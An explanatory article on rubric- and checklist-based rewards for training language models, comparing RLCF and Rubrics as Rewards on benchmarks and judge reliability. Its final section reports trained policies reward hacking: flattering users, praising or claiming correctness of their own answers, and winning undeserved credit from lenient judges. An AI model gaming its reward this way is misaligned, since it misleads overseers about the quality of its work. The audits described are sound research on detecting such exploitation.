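# Rubrics and checklists as rewards for training language models

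## How a list of criteria becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, like those teachers use to mark essays. Since July 2025, researchers have used rubrics to train large language models (LLMs). For each prompt in the training data, a model writes a separate list of what a good answer would contain. Another model, the LLM judge, compares the answers of the model being trained with the list. Its verdicts become the reward, which is the number that training is meant to increase.

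Two papers introduced the method in the same month. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Apple, calls the list a checklist and the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). *Rubrics as Rewards* (RaR), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI, calls the list a rubric. Below, "checklist" and "rubric" mean the same thing.

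### Why write a new list for every prompt

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. The model, now called the policy, writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is simple and hard to dispute for a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass tests. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has worked well for reasoning. But most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. For example, a question about a patient's treatment may have several acceptable answers that differ in completeness, tone and safety.

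For requests like these, developers have mostly relied on reward models. A reward model learns from many human choices between two answers and gives each new answer a single score, without reasons. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models overfit to superficial features, such as length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who made the choices. They also call these rewards opaque and prone to spurious correlations in a summary for Scale AI's website. The danger is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. If a reward model gives long answers slightly higher scores, the policy can learn to pad its answers.

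A developer could skip the reward model and ask a large general-purpose model to grade each answer. The grader then has to infer what matters, and it can miss a great deal. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a user wants "Hello how are you doing?" translated into Spanish. A judge without a checklist gave 100 points out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string with scraps of several languages.

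The developer could instead write down principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and have the judge apply them, as Anthropic's Constitutional AI did in 2022. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classes it among the methods that apply one fixed set of principles to every input. The survey also names a second forerunner, Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written rules directly into rewards for safety training. Because fixed principles are general, they work across many prompts but leave out details specific to one, such as a requirement that the reply contain three commas or the fact that the patient weighs 65 kg.

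Model evaluators had already started writing criteria for individual prompts. In 2024, Cook and colleagues had models generate a checklist for each instruction. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, includes a physician-written rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in total. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes both as atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a small proposition that an answer either satisfies or does not. The remaining step was to use these verdicts in training.

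### Two ways of learning from scores

RLCF and RaR use different training algorithms, and the difference matters for what a rubric score can do.

RaR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, sets out, the "advantage" of answer i is simply

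A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

where G is the number of answers in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Other terms in the objective keep the policy from changing too much in one step or drifting too far from a reference model. Only differences within the group count. If every answer to a prompt scores 0.5, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, and a small scoring error can decide whether training encourages an answer or discourages it. Because the policy keeps writing fresh answers, the rewards always apply to what it does at that point in training.

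RLCF uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The scores only determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected, so DPO treats a pair scored 90 and 40 the same as a pair scored 70 and 65.

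### Checklist feedback, step by step

Viswanathan and colleagues want each checklist item to be an objective yes/no question that tests one thing about the answer. They count an answer as acceptable only if every item gets a yes. They set these requirements partly because earlier work found that undeserved rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than undeserved penalties.

A model asked to write a checklist from an instruction alone may just repeat the instruction in pieces. One paper's method instead starts with sample answers of varying quality from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads the answers and writes a checklist of all the ways they could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

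The authors compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions and preferred the failure-based list in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. GPT-4o, judging 500 instructions, also preferred the failure-based list, 51% to 41%. The two evaluations disagreed on comprehensiveness, which the human check rated higher for the failure-based lists (82 against 74) and GPT-4o rated lower (65 against 69). The evidence that failure-based lists cover more of what matters is therefore weaker than the overall preference suggests.

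This procedure produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction, with a high sampling temperature so that they differ.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, now acting as the judge, scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average of the 25 scores stands.
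3. Where code can settle an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, a program checks it too. The program's verdict counts as 0 or 100, and the procedure averages it with the judge's score.
4. A weighted average over all items, using the importance weights, gives each answer its total.
5. The authors keep the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item and discard the rest as too alike to teach much.
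6. The answer with the higher total becomes the chosen one, the other becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

The programs handle tasks that language models are bad at, such as counting letters. They are also easy to fool, which is a reason to average their scores with the judge's rather than replace the judge. In the Spanish example, the checklist's code gave the garbled string full marks, while the judge working from the checklist gave it zero. The prompt for generating the programs limits their role by telling the model to write code only when it is certain that the code checks the requirement exactly, and by suggesting that it decline 95% of the time.

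The filter in step 5 can keep a pair whose answers differ sharply on one minor item even though their totals nearly tie, so the label rests on a small difference in total score. This seems to do little harm in practice. At discard rates of 20% and 40%, filtering on single items gave almost the same results as filtering on the total.

Judging the data took roughly four days on eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about three hours. Cutting the 25 scores to five reduced the judging time to 40 hours and reportedly kept much of the benefit.

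The name "reinforcement learning from checklist feedback" slightly overstates what the procedure does, which is offline preference training. The policy writes its answers once, before training, and the checklist is used to label them. Nothing the policy writes afterwards is scored. The paper describes the setup as offline and preference-based, and leaves the use of checklist scores in GRPO-style algorithms to future work.

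They also ran into reward hacking in their first experiments, where models trained on checklist scores sometimes produced a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview touches on everything the user asked for, which presumably earns it many yeses. To fix this, they added a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. Earlier work on trainable reward models solved a similar problem in a similar way, with three hand-picked instructions.

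The universal requirement therefore constrains the checklists with a fixed principle, the kind of criterion they were meant to improve on. Its influence depends on the length of the list. The Spanish prompt has two other items, each with a weight of 100, so the universal requirement carries a third of the total. Another of the paper's examples, a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, has five other items with weights adding up to 420, so the requirement's share is only about a fifth.

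### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues begin from four rules for a good rubric. It should rest on expert knowledge. It should cover several aspects of quality, including common mistakes ("pitfalls"). Its weights should reflect each item's importance, so that correctness counts more than style. And each item should make sense alone, so that a judge without specialist knowledge can apply it.

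Having experts write tens of thousands of rubrics would cost too much, so GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, the model received the question and a reference answer from the source dataset, which stood in for the expert. This substitute is imperfect because stronger language models wrote some of the reference answers in such datasets. The model was told to write 7 to 20 items and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. It wrote an average of 7.5 items per question, close to the minimum.

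The authors then turn a rubric into a reward in one of two ways. In explicit aggregation the judge considers each criterion separately and answers yes or no. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = (Σ w_j c_j) / (Σ w_j)

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts the rewards for all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, however long their rubrics are. Each label has a hand-set weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

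In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives a single overall score from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can let one serious error outweigh several small merits. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, so some of the opacity of reward models returns. "Rubrics as Rewards" describes fixed weights as brittle but easier to interpret, and leaves the choice to the user.

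RLVR is a special case of this formula. If a rubric's only criterion is "the answer matches the known solution", with weight 1, then r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the RLVR reward. But RLVR usually determines c_1 with a program or a known solution, whereas in RaR a language model judges every c_j.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), writes 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judges the answers, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy. Training runs for 300 steps. Rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so explicit aggregation requires about 120 yes/no verdicts per prompt, while implicit aggregation requires 16 scores, one per answer.

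### One rubric, two answers

An example from the medical dataset shows how the weights work. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg, whose blood is dangerously acidic, should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a standard formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose for the first four hours is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous.

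The rubric has seven criteria, including one pitfall. The paper prints the pitfall as "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection and gives it a negative weight. A footnote explains that pitfalls take a positive form in training, so that an answer earns credit by avoiding the mistake. On that reading, an answer meets this item if it mentions the risks. A judge that applied the positive training weight to the printed wording would instead reward answers that omit them.

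The two answers compared here, and their scores, are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper. The first briefly recommends giving about 150 mEq over four hours and correcting only part of the deficit at first, because rapid full correction can harm the patient. It shows no calculation. The second cites the patient's weight and blood values, notes that such a base deficit means severe acidosis and calls for care, works through the formula correctly, and recommends giving the full 780 mEq in four hours.

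| Criterion | Label | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 | no | depends on the judge |
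| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that needs caution | Optional | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Names the risk of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Total | | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 or 2.7 |

The safe answer scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. The unsafe answer's score depends on how the judge applies the fourth criterion, which requires the answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. A strict judge gives no credit because the answer doesn't note the lower dose, so the score is 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. A lenient judge gives the credit anyway because the calculation is well laid out, which raises the score to 2.7/5.3 = 0.51.

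That one verdict reverses the ranking of the two answers. If they were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the lenient judge's scores would put the unsafe answer just above the group average, and training would make it more likely. In a DPO pair built from the same scores, the unsafe answer would be the chosen one.

Even in the strict result, an answer that could kill the patient receives more than a third of the available credit. The instructions for writing medical rubrics define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, yet in the formula, missing an Essential item lowers the reward by only 1.0 out of 5.3, or 19%. An implicit judge might well score the answer far lower if it detects the danger.

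### Use by model developers

Large developers were adopting similar methods. The report on Moonshot AI's model, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a critic that compares answers in pairs, using a few fixed rubrics and others that staff wrote for specific kinds of instruction. This is looser than RaR's weighted formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a method closer to RaR's for general tasks, with a judge model and separate rubrics for each prompt. For the next generation, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It moved to rubric-guided training data and had the policy itself act as the judge.

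## Benchmark comparisons with reward models and plain judges

The two July 2025 papers both tested rubric rewards by training several copies of a small model, each with a different source of reward. If the copy trained with rubrics does best on a benchmark, the rubric is the likely reason. This inference is weaker when the benchmark measures nearly the same thing as one of the rewards, as happens in both papers.

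### Checklists against reward models

In its main comparison, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, on WildChat conversations. Most copies were trained with DPO, and they differed in the scorer that picked the better answer in each pair. One used checklists. Two used highly rated reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). A fourth used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge from the checklist method, without a checklist.

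Three of the five benchmarks test whether answers meet detailed constraints. IFEval uses a program to check rules that are mostly about an answer's form. InFoBench measures the share of requirements an answer meets, and the FollowBench figure below is the share of answers that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

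| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(IFEval scores are averages of four variants. The paper prints 76.0 for Skywork, but its four scores average 76.4.)

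The closest control is the same 72B judge without a checklist. It used a nearly identical prompt and also gave 25 scores per answer, but training on its labels made the model slightly or clearly worse on all five benchmarks. Training on the judge's labels with checklists improved all five. The difference between the two trained models ranges from 3.4 points on IFEval to 8.0 on InFoBench. Some of it comes from the small programs that check exact requirements, which the plain judge lacked. On FollowBench, the model trained with checklists but no programs still scored 73.8, so the checklist accounts for about 3.5 of the 5 points there.

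Fixed criteria did less well. When the 72B model rated every answer on four general qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), the trained policy rose to 80.0 on InFoBench and 52.8 on Arena-Hard but fell to 74.6 on IFEval. Training on the 72B model's answers lowered four of the five scores, with Arena-Hard dropping to 32.6, so the gains from checklist training probably did not come simply from learning from a stronger model. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found that fine-tuning on sample answers nearly matched rubric training on average.

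Checklists were the only source of labels that improved every benchmark, and they did best on all three tests of constraints. But Skywork beat them narrowly on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM also beat them. Skywork still led after AlpacaEval's correction for length. The model trained on its labels scored 41.5, while the model trained on checklist labels scored 37.1, less than a point above the base model's 36.2.

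Checklists did best on benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, and a model of human preferences did best where a judge picks the answer it prefers. This is roughly what one would expect if training improved whatever the reward measured. IFEval is the most neutral of the three constraint tests because programs do the scoring. The model trained with checklists gained 1.3 points on it, but only 0.1 on its strictest variant, which requires an answer to obey every rule in the prompt exactly. Viswanathan and colleagues caution that their trained models varied moderately on IFEval and that slight differences are probably noise. The paper's title is fair for requests with many explicit requirements, but these results point the other way for general chat.

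The consistency also depended on the starting model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning, training with checklists raised IFEval from 38.7 to 46.2 but barely changed Arena-Hard (19.6 before, 19.4 after). On FollowBench, ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat answers scored 55.8, against 51.7 for checklists. Removing the checking programs raised the checklist version's score to 55.3, so the programs seem to have hurt performance here.

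The instruction-tuned model improved most on FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer may be about. For example, a question about the central bank's next decision might also ask the model to consider inflation. The success rate on these constraints rose from 60.0 to 66.4 with checklists and fell to 52.8 with Skywork. The paper suggests that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. Such breakdowns call for caution, though, because removing the programs raised the score on format constraints, the kind programs check best, from 64.0 to 68.7.

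### Worse at predicting preferences, steadier in training

RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers of which one is known to be better. Checklist scores did rather poorly on it:

| Scorer | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 90.0 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

Skywork did even better on the harder categories, with 89.9 on Chat Hard and 98.1 on Reasoning. So the scorer that is worse at picking the preferred answer gave the more consistent training results. The paper cites earlier studies in which a reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well it trained a policy.

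The test setup may explain part of the puzzle. The model was given sample answers when it wrote checklists for training but not for RewardBench, so the benchmark measured a weaker kind of checklist.

Accuracy also ignores the size of a score difference, which mattered in training because only the 40% of pairs that differed most were used. When asked to "make a sentence with 'dense'", the policy produced two acceptable sentences about forests. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. If Skywork often exaggerates small differences like this, the filter will keep pairs that provide little training signal. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates it.

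The safety score of 71.4 is easier to explain, because a checklist derived from a request mostly checks whether the answer did what the user wanted, and the right answer to a harmful request may be a refusal. The paper says that its method does not replace safety training.

How the checklist was written mattered as much as having one. Checklists written directly from the instruction matched those built from sample failures on InFoBench (84.3), but they scored only 72.8 on FollowBench and lowered IFEval below the base model's score, to 75.8. (The paper prints an IFEval average of 76.9, which doesn't match its four component scores.) The claim to improve every benchmark therefore holds only for checklists built from sample failures.

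Cutting the number of scores per item from 25 to five more than halved the judging time and only slightly reduced performance on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent, especially on content constraints. Averaging many scores seems to help most when a requirement is open to interpretation.

### Rubrics against a direct score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler judge instructions rather than with trained reward models. Their main baseline was a judge that reads the question and answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. Training Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics gave relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

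The 31% combines two advantages. The model that wrote the rubrics had seen a reference answer, while the judge giving direct scores had not. A smaller experiment separates them. The authors trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Score from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7 |
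| Synthetic rubrics, written without references | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Synthetic rubrics, written with references | 35.9 |

Without references, rubrics add 8.1 points to the direct score. Showing the judge a reference answer adds almost as much, 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric adds another 4.2 points.

The paper's weakest rubric variant beat scoring against a reference by 0.3 points, which the paper describes with the phrase "significantly surpasses". *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) later computed 95% intervals of about two points either way for scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, so the two methods are best regarded as tied. So are human and synthetic rubrics, which is more surprising because humans also wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria, and training on human-written criteria might have been expected to give an edge.

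Other ablations changed the rubric's contents. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 for the full rubric to 34.9. Dropping the pitfalls made no difference. The authors suspect that the synthetic pitfalls were too vague, since a good one has to anticipate the mistakes a model will make. Dropping the labels that set each criterion's importance gave 38.8, so the labels apparently didn't help, though the difference is too small to show that they did harm.

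Implicit aggregation (one score for the whole rubric) beat explicit aggregation overall. A fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) did poorly. The paper concludes that effective training needs criteria written for each prompt.

The benefit of rubrics also varied with the judge used in training. On synthetic medical data, policies trained with rubrics beat those trained with direct scores by 4.7 points when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper claims that rubrics help small judges most, which fits the result for the 7-billion-parameter model better than the result for the 14-billion-parameter one.

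### When the training judge also marks the exam

The main weakness of the HealthBench results is the scoring. HealthBench grades answers against a rubric, so a model trained to satisfy rubrics has been trained on the test's format. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both to set the training reward and to score the benchmark. If that judge gives credit for merely mentioning a topic, the policy can learn to mention topics, and the same judge will then give it a higher benchmark score. Later audits with stronger judges found that GPT-4o-mini does make such errors.

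The objection largely doesn't apply to GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have known answers. A language model is used only when a program can't identify which option the policy chose. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that rubric training can improve something besides rubric scores, though it is much smaller than the headline figure for HealthBench.

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how much the judge affects results by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the two RaR datasets with five different judges and the same rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 25.7 before training to between 29.6 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 33.9 with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge alone therefore changed the score by up to 4.3 points, about as much as the 3.9 points gained by training with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

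GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, rescore them. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge fell from 33.9 to 30.8, while the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 33.8 to 33.2, turning a near tie for best judge into a 2.4-point lead for DeepSeek-V3.1. The policy trained with GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, dropped even further, from 33.5 to 28.5. Using the same judge for training and scoring, or perhaps just judges from the same family, seems to add a few points on HealthBench, which is as large as many of the differences reported above.

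Judges often disagree even when the rubric is explicit. One rubric item required an answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer argued that overriding it could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini scored this answer 4.99 and a DeepSeek model scored it 1.96.

A policy trained with the average of the Gemini and DeepSeek judges scored 30.7, well below the 33.8 reached with DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues then added two refinements.

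The first weights each judge by its confidence. Instead of taking only the rating a judge prints, the method reads the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each rating k from 1 to 5. This gives an expected rating E and a variance Var, and the judge's weight is

c = 1 / (1 + Var)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's expected rating is 3 with a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is about 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

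The second refinement discards answers on which the judges disagree strongly, by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale in the medical runs. It sets the reward for these answers to the group's average, so their GRPO advantage is zero.

Confidence weighting alone, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, scored 33.0, which also did not beat the best single judge. With the filter added, it took the lead at 36.4, and it also led with GLM-5.3-Flash, at 35.5. The two judges cost about a quarter as much as GPT-4o alone.

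However, the recipe looks sensitive to design choices. Slightly stricter filtering lowered the validation score from 36.5 to 23.5, and a simpler measure of confidence left the policy below its untrained level. On GPQA-Diamond, the ensemble's lead over the best single judge (41.2 against 40.6) was not statistically significant. Averaged over ten orderings of the answer options, the untrained model scored 37.0 and the five single-judge policies scored between 36.1 and 38.4. Rubric training therefore barely changed this newer model's result on GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark that doesn't depend on a judge's ratings.

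A small model can be a good training judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of extracting yes/no verdicts from small models. Training with its best judge, a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, raised a policy's score on the science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. These are again rubric scores, so they show only how efficiently a small judge can teach a policy to satisfy rubrics.

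### Is one criterion at a time more informative?

A checklist may help a judge by making the reward less noisy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) predicts that checklists help most when a judge's overall verdicts are erratic. Adding items can't fix a list that splits the task badly or a judge that routinely approves incomplete answers.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make a related argument with some simple mathematics. Imagine a judge comparing two answers on a single criterion m, such as the originality of a story. Let Δ be the true difference between the answers on that criterion. The chance that the judge prefers the first answer is

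p = σ(βΔ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β measures how sharply the judge responds to differences. An overall verdict mixes in everything else:

p = σ(β(αΔ + Z))

Here α is the criterion's share of the overall judgment, and Z is the combined effect of all the other criteria. A more original story may still lose because it is less coherent.

The paper then uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, to calculate how much one verdict reveals about Δ. If both comparisons are close to even, the overall verdict carries α² times as much information as the verdict on the single criterion, or 1/K² times as much when K criteria are weighted equally. For a rubric of seven equally weighted items, the overall verdict would carry about 2% as much information about originality as a direct question would.

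The argument is sound on its assumptions, but it proves less than the ratio suggests. It concerns what a judge reveals about one criterion, whereas a developer may only care which answer is better overall, which an overall verdict addresses directly. Judging K criteria separately also takes K questions, and if the developer used those to get K independent overall verdicts instead, the disadvantage of overall judging would shrink from K² to K. The argument further assumes that the judge is equally discerning in both tasks. It also seems at odds with the RaR result that training worked better with one score for the whole rubric than with separate verdicts, although that experiment used absolute scores and this argument is about comparisons.

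In their training method, a frozen copy of the policy compares the policy's answers in pairs, one criterion at a time. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps in creative writing, or every 50 in medicine, until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, so the reward keeps changing before the policy can exploit it. Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained Qwen3-4B to those from the base model 70.5% of the time. Such evidence from human readers is rare, but the annotators did not compare the stories with those of a model trained with ordinary rubric rewards.

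On HealthBench the method improved on the base model by 14.6%, against 8.3% for the paper's version of RaR. But pairwise comparison, the gradual schedule and separate criteria all changed together, so this comparison isn't a test of the information argument by itself. The ablations suggest that different parts of the method matter in fiction and medicine. In fiction, pairwise comparison without the schedule won 69.6% of contests with the base model, close to the full method's 73.9%. In medicine, the schedule with absolute scores produced nearly all of the improvement, a gain of 13.4%.

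The medical result also casts some doubt on whether every prompt needs its own rubric. Motwani and colleagues used the same 13 criteria for every conversation and did slightly better than with prompt-specific rubrics, which gained 13.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found generic criteria inadequate, but theirs were four broad virtues. The 13 criteria are more specific. One, for instance, is whether an answer conveys urgency when symptoms are dangerous. Motwani and colleagues also drew them partly from HealthBench's own rubrics. A good general list for the field may therefore provide some of what a prompt-specific rubric does, at least when its writers know what the benchmark scores.

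## Checking trained models with judges that did not set the reward

Researchers who trained models on rubrics soon found that the models learned to exploit the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (August 2025), Huang and colleagues reported models that flattered the user or praised their own answers, and wrote extra rubrics to penalize this. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues at Meta found odd artifacts and long self-evaluations that fooled the judge, and also added criteria against them. The universal requirement in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists had a similar purpose.

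The problem persists in *OPD Before RL* (2026), which describes answers that earned high scores by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from in those groups.

Anyone who reads the answers can spot this kind of trick. It is harder to tell whether an ordinary-looking answer deserves its higher score. To check this, researchers need judges that were not used in the training.

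### Credit that stronger judges reject

The most detailed audit of this kind is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026. Three of them also co-wrote the RaR paper.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else the same. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

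Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit, the more harmful kind of error in training, in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The audit's main measure is the exploitation rate. It looks at the criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy, according to the training judge, and asks what share of them the whole panel rejects:

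E(t) = (Σ w N_t J_t) / (Σ w N_t)

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N_t is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J_t is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the policy gains ten credits of equal weight and all three reference judges reject the same four, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as deserved if even one reference judge accepts it, so the measure is lenient towards the policy.

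| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. The 65% rate for medicine covers only new credits, not those the policy already had, so it doesn't show how much of the total reward was false. The rate can also rise without the policy finding a new way to exploit the judge. Once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits come from borderline verdicts that happen to flip, and a lenient judge gets many of those wrong.

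The panel's scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then drifted down to 0.36, while the training reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200 and fell back to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and stayed close to that score. Training with a weak judge helped at first, but it went on too long, and the training reward did not show the later decline.

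With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using a score (macro-F1) that gives equal weight to recognizing passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The difference between the judges looks small given how differently the training runs turned out. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, as well as the panel members did. So when the panel rejects a credit from GPT-OSS-120B, it is hard to know which is wrong, and some of the remaining 15–28% may be ordinary disagreement.

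### What the judges get wrong

The audit collected 53,447 undeserved credits. GPT-5.4 summarized the reason for each in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the reasons into three groups of roughly equal size. One rubric item requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below use this item to show how the groups differ.

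- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** An answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution, and the judge accepts half of the criterion as the whole. The lenient judge in the bicarbonate example made this mistake.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** An answer says only that pregnancy dilutes the blood. The judge infers the comparison between plasma and red cells and credits it as if the answer had stated it.
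- **Topic instead of claim (29.4%).** An answer says that a woman's blood changes in many ways during pregnancy. It is on the right topic, and the judge doesn't check for the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same for both judges and changed little during training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

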